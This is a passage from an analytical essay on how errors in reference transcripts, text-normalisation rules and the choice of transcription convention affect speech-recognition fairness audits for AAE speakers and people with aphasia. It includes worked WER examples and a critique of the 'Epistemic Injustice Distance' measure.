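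*Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription of ordinary American telephone conversations, and 9.6% for quick transcription. Some of those errors may be differences of convention. Even so, the reference error rates in the example above are plausible, and they are of the same order as the WERs of the best current systems.

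In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon (2022) found that transcribers agreed with each other more on one group's speech than on another's. The study used requests that people in the United States had spoken to a voice assistant. The researchers had no demographic data on individual speakers, so they compared ZIP codes in which at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, which they do not name, with all other ZIP codes. Three people transcribed each request independently.

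| | Selected ZIP codes | All others |
|---|---|---|
| All three transcripts agree | 40.5% | 51.0% |
| Two agree | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| All three differ | 26.2% | 16.9% |

By these figures, two randomly chosen transcribers would disagree on about 48% of requests from the selected ZIP codes and 38% of those from other ZIP codes. (The paper gives 37.3% and 27.6%, which count only one disagreeing pair, rather than two, when two of the three transcripts agree.) The recogniser's WER was also about 1.4 times as high for the selected ZIP codes. Dheram and colleagues suggest a common cause, which is that transcribers, like the software, may have had too little exposure to the speech of an underserved group. Transcripts can disagree without either being wrong, because a single differing word counts as a disagreement even when the difference is only a matter of convention. The team chose the census category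 because the recogniser was least confident about it, so other groups would probably differ less. Still, the study shows that the same procedure can yield less dependable references for the group with the higher WER.

Transcribers often fail to hear slips of the tongue and instead type what the speaker meant, according to *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), while recognisers usually write the slip as spoken. If an audit uses verbatim references, those for a group that makes more slips, such as people with aphasia, could therefore contain more mistakes.

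The disadvantaged group may sometimes have the more accurate transcripts. Linguists who know AAE transcribed CORAAL, and Heuser and colleagues note that these linguists had access to each whole recording, while the commercial transcribers in that study received only a section. If CORAAL's references are more accurate than those for the white speakers in another collection, a − b is negative and an audit that compares the two collections understates the gap.

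### Systems that repeat the mistakes

Several leading recognisers repeat mistakes in a well-known set of reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study from the voice software company Hume AI, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 openly available models on VoxPopuli, a public benchmark of speeches in the European Parliament. To find faulty references, they flagged places where four otherwise accurate models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. There were 1,113 such places, affecting 40% of the clips and roughly 3% of the reference words. Human annotators had separately corrected part of the benchmark, and 93% of the flagged changes also appeared in their corrections.

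The six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, repeated 18% to 30% of the flagged mistakes. The other five, with WERs of 6.5% or more, repeated less than 10%. Measured on the human corrections, the six repeated 38% to 52% and the other five repeated 7% to 19%.

With r at 3%, the formula above roughly estimates how much the faulty references raise each model's WER. Whisper-large-v3 repeated 2% of the flagged mistakes, so its WER rises by about 2.9 points. Cohere-Transcribe repeated 30%, so its WER rises by only 1.2 points. This gives Cohere-Transcribe a 1.7-point advantage on a benchmark where the six best models are within 0.4 points of each other.

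The leading models left out some words that they could recognise. Members of the Parliament often begin with "Thank you, Mr President", and VoxPopuli's references systematically omit it. Nothing in the audio justifies the omission, though one could call it a convention. In a set of clips with this opening, five models transcribed the phrase at least 89% of the time, while the six leading models almost never did. When the researchers cut the audio down to the phrase alone, the same six transcribed it 67% to 100% of the time.

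The surrounding sound appears to trigger the behaviour. Many of the models repeated fewer mistakes when a generic synthetic voice read the same words, and five of the six leading models did so when the researchers added a few seconds of unrelated conversation to the original clip. In three models, Lebryk and colleagues also suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with the benchmark's sound, which cut the repeated mistakes by 82% to 92%. On the affected clips, this raised WER against the faulty references, which are used for the usual score, but lowered it by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones.

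Among real speakers, Lebryk and colleagues compared only those who also appear in the benchmark's public training data with those who do not. The six leading models repeated about as many mistakes for one group as for the other (22% and 26%). They did not measure gaps between accents, races or genders, so the study does not show that repeated mistakes distort any fairness audit. Auditors still have reason to worry about published archives, because the effect depends on the recording and the voice, and two groups' recordings often come from different archives. New recordings reduce the problem. On parliamentary speeches from June 2026, which are too recent for any of the models to have trained on, the share of repeated mistakes ranged from 7% to 19%, compared with 2% to 30% on the benchmark.

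### Making references more accurate

The obvious remedy is to hire transcribers who know the variety, but in the Philadelphia experiment a transcriber's race was a poor guide to that knowledge. Black reporters did not transcribe AAE significantly more accurately than white ones, and Jones and Kalbfeld recall that the Black reporters often stressed that they "don't speak like that". Only about seven Black reporters took part, too few to rule out a moderate advantage. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Inquirer reported that the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. An auditor would learn more from a short test on sample recordings than from a demographic label. An accent label on an order to a transcription company is an even weaker guide. Heuser and colleagues tried one and could not rule out that some of the same people had worked on both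 the labelled and the unlabelled order.

The 2019 paper on disfluencies cites a reduction of only 5% to 20% in the error rate when a second person checks each transcript. In the worked example, a 20% reduction for both groups would lower the reference error rates to 4% and 1.6%, and the measured gap would still be 2.4 points too large.

Comparing independent transcripts catches more mistakes, because two people seldom make the same random slip. In Amazon's procedure, any version that two of the three transcribers agreed on became the reference. A fourth person listened and decided only when all three differed. But people who don't know a dialect tend to misunderstand it in the same way. If two transcribers hear stressed "been" as "Ben", they outvote the one who heard it correctly, and the fourth person never listens. Majority voting removes random mistakes better than systematic ones, and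 systematic mistakes are more likely to differ between speaker groups.

Many teams save time by starting from a recogniser's output and correcting it. Transcription by hand takes four to ten times as long as the recording, and *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from machine output can halve the work at similar quality. It also warns that the result may be biased if the transcriber is not conscientious. Even conscientious transcribers may be affected, because people who have read a transcript tend to hear what it contains. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) discuss the danger of this effect, known as priming, when people check machine transcripts. They made their own references by correcting the output of CrisperWhisper, the system they were evaluating, on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester.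 All three corrected the text in turn, one of them in several rounds, and they found errors in around 10% of it. Linguists looking for errors will miss fewer than a hurried transcriber would, but any error they missed stayed in the reference and was counted as correct output, so the true figure is more likely to be above 10% than below it.

Machine translation has a similar problem. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 passages that were machine-translated into Hindi and then corrected by people. The corrected versions were closer to the output of the system that wrote the draft 2.3 times as often as they were closer to a newer model's output. Using such texts as references reversed the quality ranking of systems.

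In a speech audit, transcribers correcting a machine draft are probably most likely to accept its errors where the speech is hardest to make out. If that is mostly one group's speech, the references will hide more of the system's errors for that group, and the audit will understate the gap between groups. The audit will also favour the system that wrote the draft over its competitors. Levit, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, raise this second problem and propose using two separate crowds, one to supply candidate transcripts and another to pick the best. In their comparison, this produced better transcripts than showing people the machine's version. But the second crowd can only choose among the candidates it receives, so someone in the first has to understand the speaker's dialect.

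A safer use of recognisers is to find suspicious passages in a finished reference, as Lebryk and colleagues did, and have a person check them. This too may work less well for the group that matters most, because where recognisers are weak, they will agree with each other less often and leave more real mistakes unflagged. They may also agree on "She's happy" and flag a reference that correctly has "She happy".

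Auditors who cannot redo every transcript can recheck a random sample from each group, using one written convention. With 5,000 words per group, about half an hour of speech, the 3-point difference in the worked example would have a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. The margin would be wider in practice because mistakes cluster by speaker, so the sample should include many speakers. The auditors can then score the systems on the sample against both the original and the corrected references. The change in the gap directly estimates the bias, without assuming how many of the mistakes each system repeats.

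## Cleaning both texts before scoring

A transcriber and a recogniser may both get every word right but write the words differently. If the reference has "twenty five dollars" and the output has "$25", the scoring program finds no match and counts three errors in three words. Auditors therefore run both texts through a cleaning program before aligning them. Technical papers call this step normalisation or text standardisation, and the program a normaliser.

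Many cleaning rules only remove formatting differences, but others delete or rewrite words that one group of speakers uses more than another, which can change the measured gap between groups.

### What the rules remove

| Operation | Example | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Case and punctuation | "Okay." becomes "okay" | Little about the speaker |
| Numbers | "twenty five" becomes "25" | Little about the speaker |
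| Contractions | "she's" becomes "she is" | The use of a short form |
| Spelling variants | "aks" becomes "ask" | A dialect pronunciation |
| Fillers | "um" and "mhm" disappear | Hesitation, and some answers |
| Fragments | "h- he" becomes "he" | False starts and stutters |
| Repetitions | "he he" becomes "he" | Stutters, and emphasis |

Removing details of pronunciation from transcripts can make an audit fairer. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts because no recogniser outputs "aks". Otherwise, every "aks" in a reference would have counted as an error, even when the system correctly wrote "ask", and the extra errors would have fallen on speakers of AAE.

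Deleting fillers is harder to judge, because they can carry meaning. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested programs that label what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as asking a question or agreeing. Removing fillers consistently made the labels less accurate on two collections of recordings but had mixed effects on a third. The same rules may therefore remove different cues from different collections, which is a concern for any audit that takes each group's speech from a different archive.

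Deleting repeated phrases during cleaning can also hide a system's own errors. One of the Whisper outputs quoted earlier reads "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of" and has a WER of 1.2 against its ten-word reference. If the cleaning program deletes the repetitions, four words remain and the WER falls to 1.0, the same as for an empty transcript. If one group's speech causes more of these repetitions, the rule will understate the gap between groups.

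### Two published sets of rules

Koenecke and colleagues cleaned the references first and then both texts. In the references, they respelled "aks" and deleted the transcribers' notes on laughter, breathing, redacted words and unintelligible speech. Notes on unintelligible speech appeared in 16% of the snippets from Black speakers' interviews and 11% of those from white speakers'. Without the note, any word a system outputs for that stretch counts as an insertion, so the deletion could have widened the gap between the groups. It seems to have had little effect, because the results were nearly identical when the team excluded these snippets.

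They then put both texts in lowercase, wrote numerals as words, removed punctuation and merged variant spellings. "Cuz" became "cause", "gonna" became "going to" and "tryna" became "trying to". They also deleted nine filler words and all expletives, because the five systems handled these words differently.

The most widely used normaliser today is the one that OpenAI released with Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). For English it has 12 steps, which do the following:

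- delete anything in brackets or parentheses
- delete six fillers ("hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um")
- expand contractions, including informal ones
- write numbers and sums of money in digits
- change British spellings to American ones
- strip the remaining symbols, accents and extra spaces

The aim of cleaning is to penalise a system only for getting a word wrong, not for formatting it differently. Radford and colleagues call the result imperfect and do not claim that the cleaned text is more correct than the original.

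Mei and colleagues trace this normaliser to Koenecke and colleagues' rules, but its published description names no earlier study as a source, and the two sets differ in ways that matter for dialect. A good example is "imma", a form associated with AAE. Koenecke and colleagues respelled it as "ima". The version of the Whisper normaliser that Hugging Face (2022) adapted for its Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, expands it to "i am going to". Suppose the reference has "imma go home" and the output has "I'm going to go home":

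| Rules | Reference | Output | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | ima go home | im going to go home | 3/3 |
| Hugging Face | i am going to go home | i am going to go home | 0/6 |

The same speech and output have a WER of 100% under one set of rules and 0% under the other. A speaker who says "I'm gonna go home" would have a WER of 0% under both.

The lists of fillers differ too. Hugging Face's version deletes 20, while the original normaliser deletes six. One of the 20 is "em", so the program would apparently also strip the word from "tell 'em". If the reference has "tell 'em" and the output has "tell them", the scoring program counts "them" as an insertion, an error created by the cleaning.

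Mei and colleagues started from the Whisper normaliser and added steps before and after it. AphasiaBank's transcribers had replaced names with placeholders, so the team changed "Connie" in an output to "firstname". They removed the speaker labels and time stamps that Rev AI inserts, and rewrote "12:00" as "12 o'clock" because the normaliser would otherwise have turned it into a plain number. After running the normaliser, they deleted 11 more fillers and put a space between all digits. Without the spaces, if a participant counts aloud and the reference has "1 2 3 4 5" but the output has "12345", the program counts five errors even though the digits are the same.

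They also had to decide how to handle sounds that are not words, which are common in aphasia. They kept invented words that ordinary spelling can represent, such as "wizardess", but dropped every snippet containing a sound that could not be spelled this way. Dropping these snippets avoids scoring systems without a usable reference transcript, but it also removes some of the most disordered speech from the audit. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than it would be for everything the participants said.

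### Languages other than English

The Whisper normaliser does much less for languages other than English. It lowercases the text, deletes anything in brackets, and replaces punctuation, symbols and marks with spaces. Radford and colleagues say they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write fuller rules for every language.

*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that researchers often overlook how cleaning treats numbers in different languages. Cleaning makes "twenty five" and "25" match in English, but it does not do the same for their equivalents in German or Polish, where every number that a system writes in digits may count as an error. A comparison between English speakers and speakers of another language would therefore mix the system's mistakes with errors caused by missing cleaning rules.

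Replacing marks with spaces can do more damage. In Hindi's script and many related ones, the program treats the signs for most vowels as marks. Replacing them with spaces breaks words into strings of consonants, and words that differ only in their vowels become the same. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* cites earlier work in which this made recognisers of Indic languages look better than they were. The documentation of *whisper normalizer*, the package that Mei and colleagues used, warns of problems in Indic and other low-resource languages, and the package has separate rules for the Indic ones.

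Auditors can write cleaning rules for the variety they are studying. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a small test set for Cameroon Pidgin English and the mixed urban variety Camfranglais, keeps accented letters and marks. It also keeps apostrophes because they are part of French words such as "j'ai". It lists its rules in order and defines separate WERs for the raw and cleaned text.

Cleaning can also change which system looks best. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) tested six sizes of Whisper on speech from aircraft cockpits. The large model had a lower WER than the faster Turbo model without cleaning (68.5% against 70.2%), but a higher one with Whisper's English normaliser (52.1% against 48.9%). *OpenWER* (2026) compares Whisper's normaliser with a simpler one on 691,648 transcriptions in 52 languages.

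These studies compare normalisers across languages, models or tasks, so they do not show how cleaning affects the gap between groups of speakers. The best evidence on this comes from Mei and colleagues, who scored the same recordings at five levels of cleaning.

### One sentence at five levels

Mei and colleagues illustrate the levels with a sentence from a speaker with aphasia, who begins "H- h- he he wanted to", breaks off to try "they were um, ball" and ends with "they were having a ball". Without punctuation, the whole sentence has 15 words, if each fragment counts as one. Suppose that a system outputs "he wanted to they were having a bowl", which leaves out the disfluencies and gets the last word wrong. Suppose that another system writes down everything, including the disfluencies, and makes the same mistake at the end. The cleaning program applies each level to the reference and the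 output alike:

| Removed from both texts | Words in reference | WER, fluent output | WER, verbatim output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 8/15 = 53.3% | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| Fillers | 14 | 7/14 = 50.0% | 1/14 = 7.1% |
| Also fragments | 12 | 5/12 = 41.7% | 1/12 = 8.3% |
| Also repeated words | 11 | 4/11 = 36.4% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| Also repeated phrases | 8 | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |

(Mei and colleagues print the second version with only one "he". This looks like a slip, since their third version has two again.)

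The fluent output contains nothing to clean, so only the reference changes. Each word removed from the reference eliminates one deletion error, and the WER falls from 53.3% to 12.5%.

The verbatim output has one error at every step, "bowl" for "ball". Its WER nearly doubles because the reference shrinks from 15 words to eight. Correctly transcribed disfluencies lower a system's WER by adding words to the denominator, and cleaning removes that benefit. After the last step, the two outputs are identical, so their scores are too.

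The last step also requires judgement, because deleting exact repetitions is not enough. The speaker abandoned "they were ball" and started again, and only "they were" is an exact repetition. To produce the eight-word version, the program must also delete the first "ball" but keep the second.

### The experiment on aphasic speech

Mei and colleagues applied the five levels to all 6,185 snippets and all six services. These are the WERs averaged over the services, with the gaps rounded separately:

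| Removed from both texts | Aphasia | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% | 32.8% | 25.5 points |
| Fillers | 25.3% | 12.5% | 12.8 points |
| Also fragments | 23.3% | 12.2% | 11.2 points |
| Also repeated words | 23.0% | 12.0% | 11.0 points |
| Also repeated phrases | 22.8% | 11.8% | 11.0 points |

The error rates are higher than the 12% to 17% reported earlier for the same speakers with aphasia because here every snippet has equal weight, however short.

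In the first row, the gap halves when fillers are removed, but fillers alone can hardly explain the change. Control speakers would have to say about 30 fillers for every 100 other words for missing fillers to raise their WER from 12.5% to 32.8%. Amazon's service also keeps fillers in its output, so they should have added few errors to its score, yet its WER for control speakers fell from 32% to 13% at this step. The uncleaned texts may also have kept their capitals and punctuation, but Mei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

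The other four rows are more useful and show a modest effect. Removing fragments as well as fillers significantly lowered the WER for speakers with aphasia on all six services. Removing repeated words as well made no significant difference for Amazon, Microsoft or Rev AI. The average gap shrank by just under 2 points from the lightest of these four levels to the heaviest. Mei and colleagues write that the average WERs for speakers with aphasia are within 2 points of each other at every level, although their table caption gives 3. Both figures roughly fit the four cleaned versions, but neither fits when the uncleaned version is included.

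For two services, the WER for speakers with aphasia rose slightly with more cleaning. Google's rose from 20% to 21% when the program removed repeated phrases, and Rev AI's rose from 18% to 19% when the program removed repeated words. The services may have transcribed many of the repetitions correctly, so that removing them took correct words out of the score, but rounding could also explain part of such small changes.

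The gap changed more for some services than it did on average. AssemblyAI's gap fell from 16 points with only fillers removed to 11 with full cleaning, while Amazon's stayed at 12. An auditor who removed only fillers would report that AssemblyAI served speakers with aphasia much less equally than Amazon, while an auditor who used full cleaning would find the two about the same.

Cleaning also changed the accuracy rankings. For speakers with aphasia, Microsoft had a lower WER than AssemblyAI when the program removed only fillers (28% against 30%), but a higher one after full cleaning (26% against 24%). Mei and colleagues also write that Amazon overtakes OpenAI's Whisper under extensive cleaning, but their tables show the opposite, with Amazon ahead by 1 point after the removal of fillers and Whisper ahead by about 2 after full cleaning. Either way, only services that were already close changed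 places. Rev AI had the lowest WER in all four cleaned versions.

Mei and colleagues used the heaviest cleaning for their main results, because the people with aphasia whom they surveyed preferred transcripts of that kind.

### Cleaning one text or both

A change of about 2 points is small compared with the effect of transcription conventions. In Choi and colleagues' study, switching the references from verbatim to non-verbatim widened the gap between non-fluent and control speakers by 8 points, with the same audio and the same output. Both experiments add or remove much the same material (fillers, fragments and repetitions), but Mei and colleagues removed it from both the reference and the output, while Choi and colleagues changed only the reference.

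In the worked sentence, if the program removes all disfluencies from both texts, the verbatim output has one error in eight words, a WER of 12.5%. If it cleans only the reference, the output's seven extra words also count as insertions, making eight errors in eight words, a WER of 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a gap between groups. Suppose that speakers with aphasia say 20 disfluent words for every 100 others and control speakers say 5. Suppose also that a system makes 12 errors in the 100 other words for the first group and 6 for the second. If a verbatim system transcribes every disfluency correctly and a non-verbatim system omits them all, the results are:

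| Output | Cleaning | Aphasia | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Neither text | 10.0% | 5.7% | 4.3 points |
| Non-verbatim | Neither text | 26.7% | 10.5% | 16.2 points |
| Either | Both texts | 12.0% | 6.0% | 6.0 points |
| Verbatim | Reference only | 32.0% | 11.0% | 21.0 points |

Cleaning both texts gives the two systems the same score, which is right if the audit is meant to measure only the words the speaker intended. It widens the verbatim system's gap between the groups from 4.3 points to 6.0, only because the same number of errors is divided by fewer reference words. Cleaning only the reference widens that gap to 21 points because it counts correctly transcribed disfluencies as errors, 20 per 100 words for one group and 5 for the other.

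In principle, auditors could remove much of the mismatch that Choi and colleagues measured by cleaning their outputs and references together. Some would remain, because human transcribers also reword and punctuate in ways that no list of rules can reverse. A program can delete an "um" from a verbatim transcript, but it cannot restore one that the transcriber left out.

A cleaning rule applied to both texts can still change only one of them. AphasiaBank's transcribers marked every filler and fragment with a code, so a program can find them reliably in the reference, but a recogniser's output has no such codes. If a speaker says "h- he" and the system writes "her he", the program deletes "h-" from the reference but leaves "her" in the output, where it counts as an insertion. This is a fair error to count, because the speaker did not say "her". Even after full cleaning, however, the audit's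 results still depend on disfluency, because a speaker with more fragments gives the system more chances to make such errors.

### Grammar that cleaning leaves alone

Cleaning rules deal with spelling and short forms much better than with grammar. One of the Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' audit said "he a pastor", leaving out the verb as AAE allows. A system might write "he's a pastor", or it might write the sentence as spoken and meet a reference in which the transcriber had added the verb. The Whisper normaliser expands "he's" to "he is" and leaves "he a" unchanged:

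| Reference | Output | WER before cleaning | WER after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| he a pastor | he's a pastor | 1/3 (substitution) | 1/3 (insertion) |
| he's a pastor | he a pastor | 1/3 (substitution) | 1/4 (deletion) |
| he's a pastor | he's a pastor | 0/3 | 0/4 |

Cleaning changes the type of error, and sometimes the denominator, but does not remove the error. In the second row, the system's output matches exactly what the speaker said but is still scored as having an error. In the third, the transcriber and the system both added the verb, and the score does not show either addition.

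Recognisers that predict words from context may add an "is" that the speaker left out, because it makes the phrase more predictable. Koenecke and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to measure the perplexity of such phrases, which is roughly the number of plausible ways to continue them. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". However, they could not inspect the language models inside the commercial services, and they attributed most of the racial gap to pronunciation and rhythm rather than grammar.

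The low frequency of such grammar supports them, at least for the systems of that time. Koenecke and colleagues found an average of 0.5 grammatical features of AAE per 47 words in 150 snippets that a linguist coded by hand. If each feature caused one false error, Black speakers' WER would rise by about 1 point, compared with a gap of 16 points. One point matters more now that some models' gaps on read speech are 1 to 8 points, and the increase would be larger for speakers who use the dialect more heavily.

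The existing rules handle short forms such as "gonna", which accounted for far fewer of the differences that Heuser and colleagues found than grammar did. A new rule could delete "is" and "are" from both texts, so that "he a pastor" and "he is a pastor" would match. But it would also hide real mistakes with those verbs, for every speaker, and it would not count a system's rewriting of AAE as an error. A rule that inserted the missing verb would also leave that rewriting uncounted, and it would need to parse the sentence first.

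Auditors can count these cases instead of trying to clean them away. They could run Heuser and colleagues' automatic grammar tests on each group's errors and report in how many the system replaced one grammar with the other. The tests would miss verbs that the transcriber had already added to the reference, so someone would still have to check a sample against the audio.

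## Whether one transcript can be the standard for everyone

The transcription convention changes the measured gap between groups, and cleaning both texts by rule removes only part of the effect. The result of an audit with one reference per recording therefore depends partly on which convention the auditor chose. Choi and colleagues use the term "reference monism" for scoring every speaker against a single convention as if it were the truth, and they argue that this practice can wrong speakers, apart from any failure of the software.

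### The argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. Several transcription conventions are legitimate.
2. A system's score depends on which one the evaluator enforces.
3. The cost of enforcing one falls more heavily on some groups than on others.
4. Imposing one without acknowledging the choice is therefore an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

Choi and colleagues call a transcription convention legitimate if a profession recognises it, its choices serve an identifiable purpose, and nobody devised it to make a particular system look good or bad. The verbatim, non-verbatim and legal conventions all meet these criteria. A court, a caption reader and a speech therapist need different texts.

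However, the definition is broad enough to count a convention even for recordings on which nobody would use it, which is why the study includes legal transcripts of aphasia interviews. It also favours established professions. Choi and colleagues concede that a convention can be dominant without having any authority for the speakers being transcribed, and that researchers, rather than members of the community, often wrote the conventions for a community's speech.

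They also make the stronger claim that there is no single true transcript behind the conventions. In the forensic experiment, eight trained transcribers produced different texts, which they attribute to "legitimate interpretive stances" rather than error. But some of those differences were about which of two similar-sounding words the speaker had said, and the speaker had said only one of them. The argument holds without the stronger claim, because people can write the same words down in several defensible ways.

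The best-supported step in the argument is that scores depend on the transcription convention. Changing the reference transcripts reversed rankings of systems on podcasts, stuttered speech and aphasic speech. The other two steps need more work, because one relies on a new measure and the other on a moral claim.

### A measure of the cost

To show that the cost falls unequally, Choi and colleagues define the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID). For a given system and group of speakers,

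EID = WER under the enforced convention − lowest WER under any accepted convention

They take non-verbatim as the enforced convention, because the main public benchmarks use references without disfluencies. For version 2 of Rev AI in verbatim mode, the calculation is:

| Group | WER, non-verbatim references | Lowest WER | EID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.76% | 4.03% (verbatim) | 4.73 points |
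| Fluent aphasia | 26.06% | 13.92% (legal) | 12.14 points |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 30.44% | 17.53% (verbatim) | 12.91 points |

EID is 8.18 points higher for non-fluent speakers than for control speakers, which Choi and colleagues interpret as the extra burden of the enforced convention. The WER gap between the two groups grows by the same 8.18 points when the references change from verbatim to non-verbatim, so in this case EID adds a moral interpretation to a difference already present in the WERs.

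Control speakers' WER rises more as a proportion of its lowest value, although it rises less in percentage points. Percentage points seem the better unit here, since they correspond to words that someone would have to correct.

How much disfluency raises a speaker's error count depends partly on the type of disfluency. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compared speakers' disfluencies in five-minute samples with the errors that CrisperWhisper made. The speaker with the most disfluencies, 111, had a fairly average number of errors. Most of his disfluencies were fillers, and the system transcribed 93% of all fillers correctly, compared with 30% to 56% of broken-off and partly repeated words. A speaker who says "um" a lot may therefore have few extra errors when the system and the references are both verbatim.

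EID has a more serious limit. It is zero when the system's own style matches the enforced convention, however badly the system serves one of the groups. Version 3 of Rev AI in non-verbatim mode has its lowest WER on non-verbatim references for every group, so its EID is zero for all of them. Yet its WER on those references is 21.61% for non-fluent speakers and 7.77% for control speakers, a gap of 13.84 points. A system that returned an empty transcript would also have an EID of zero, because its WER would be 100% under every convention. Choi and colleagues point this out and defend it, since they want to isolate what the convention adds to ordinary recognition errors. That aim is reasonable, but it means that EID can't replace the WER gap between groups.

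A second problem is that the convention with the lowest WER is the one that suits the system, and it may not suit the speakers. Choi and colleagues regard verbatim transcription as the convention that does justice to aphasic speech. If an evaluator enforces it on version 2 of Rev AI in non-verbatim mode, EID is 12.80 points for non-fluent speakers and 3.68 for control speakers, a difference of 9.12. The difference is smaller, 8.18, when the evaluator enforces the convention that supposedly does not do justice to these speakers. By this measure, enforcing verbatim transcription is the greater injustice, simply because the software leaves out disfluencies.

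The result also depends on how many conventions the evaluator accepts. Adding a convention can lower the minimum but never raise it, so EID can only stay the same or grow. Without the legal convention, the table's figure for fluent aphasia would be 11.11 points instead of 12.14.

The formal definition of EID also differs from how the published figures are calculated. The definition finds the lowest WER for each utterance and then averages, but the published figures are calculated by subtracting one group-level WER from another. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a group has two utterances of equal length, with WERs of 10% and 30% on verbatim references and 20% each on non-verbatim ones. The group's WER is 20% under both conventions, so the published method gives an EID of zero. The lowest WERs for the two utterances are 10% and 20%, which average 15%, so the formal definition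 gives an EID of 5 points.

The published gaps for version 3 in legal mode are inconsistent, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Choi and colleagues report that control speakers bear 1.37 points more than non-fluent speakers, but their table of gaps implies that non-fluent speakers bear 0.81 points more.

Choi and colleagues define another quantity, the hermeneutical gap, which is closer to the measure needed for the argument. It is the WER between the enforced reference and a reference in the group's own convention, with no speech recogniser involved. However, they don't report it by group. They also estimated the distances between conventions using each system's output, so their estimate of the distance between the verbatim and non-verbatim references varies from 6.8% to 10.9% across systems, although the transcripts are the same.

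### Whether the cost is an injustice

The term "epistemic injustice" comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. One form, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice makes people believe a speaker less than they should. Another, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people lack the shared concepts they need to explain their experience to others, because they have been shut out of the places where those concepts develop. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no common name for it.

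Choi and colleagues apply the second idea to transcripts. A false start or self-repair by a person with aphasia can inform a diagnosis or show recovery, and clinicians have conventions for recording these features. Non-verbatim references leave them out. On this view, evaluators who use only such references fail to use existing concepts and treat meaningful parts of a person's speech as noise.

The obvious objection is that WER measures how well software performs. If Rev AI's output has a WER of 30.44% on someone's speech, a reader will conclude that Rev AI works badly for that person, not that the person is less credible. A harsh score might even help by pushing the company to improve. Choi and colleagues say that lower credibility follows downstream, but they do not test this. It could happen if companies tune their systems to benchmarks with cleaned references, the systems learn to leave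 out disfluencies, and a clinician who needs those disfluencies as evidence receives a transcript without them. The harm would then come from the product and would depend on who uses the transcript and for what.

There is good evidence that recognition failures can damage people's confidence as speakers. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. More than half (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a difficulty with voice technology, and many blamed themselves for errors they knew were not their fault. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." But the participants were reacting to software that had misunderstood them, not to how an auditor had scored it, and the survey did not ask which style of transcript they wanted.

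Choi and colleagues also waver on what the wrong is. They distinguish an evaluator who claims to have the one true transcript from one who has the resources for only one convention and admits it. They say that writing "WER = 15% (non-verbatim)" instead of "WER = 15%" is enough to acknowledge that accuracy is relative to a convention. If that label removes the wrong, EID does not measure the wrong, because non-fluent speakers' 12.91 points are the same with or without the label. If it does not, every audit with a single reference is unjust, even one that uses the convention the speakers chose.

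The first reading is easier to defend, and there is evidence that evaluators often leave the label out. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) classified 228 papers on stuttered-speech technology. About 59% of the speech recognition papers aimed at transcripts without the stuttering, but few said so, and the team often had to infer the aim from the data or the intended application. They could not determine the aim of about 7% of the speech recognition papers.

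Whether it is wrong to score people's speech against a cleaned transcript also depends on whether they would choose that transcript, and the argument alone does not show whether they would.

### What speakers and clinicians want

Mei and colleagues recruited seven people with aphasia from a weekly conversation group run by Boston University's aphasia centre, and six of them answered an online question about transcription style. The question offered the versions of the "having a ball" sentence described earlier, from fully verbatim to fully cleaned. All six chose the most heavily cleaned version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and strongly agreed that it best reflected what the speaker had meant to say. Choi is also a joint first author of this study, so two pieces of work by the same researcher support different conclusions.

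This reverses the direction of the injustice that Choi and colleagues describe. Suppose we replace the lowest WER in the EID formula with the WER under the convention that the speakers prefer, taking non-verbatim as the nearest match to the survey's answer. For Rev AI version 2 in verbatim mode, scoring non-fluent speakers against verbatim references then gives 17.53% − 30.44%, or −12.91 points. The system looks better than it would by the standard these speakers chose, because verbatim scoring counts transcribed disfluencies as correct when the speakers would want them removed.

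However, six responses are weak evidence. Even a random sample of six would have about a 5% chance of giving a unanimous answer if only 61% of people with aphasia shared the preference (0.61 to the power of six). This sample was not random, because everyone in it came from one support group that discusses research and technology, and people with severe aphasia would find an online survey hard to complete. The six respondents also judged only one sentence. Mei and colleagues defend the sample size by pointing to the rarity of aphasia and to similar studies with 10 to 13 interviewees, and they are interviewing a larger group.

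A single community standard would also conflict with some of the respondents' comments. Several wanted users to be able to choose the style, and some thought a person might want less cleaning after more years of speech therapy.

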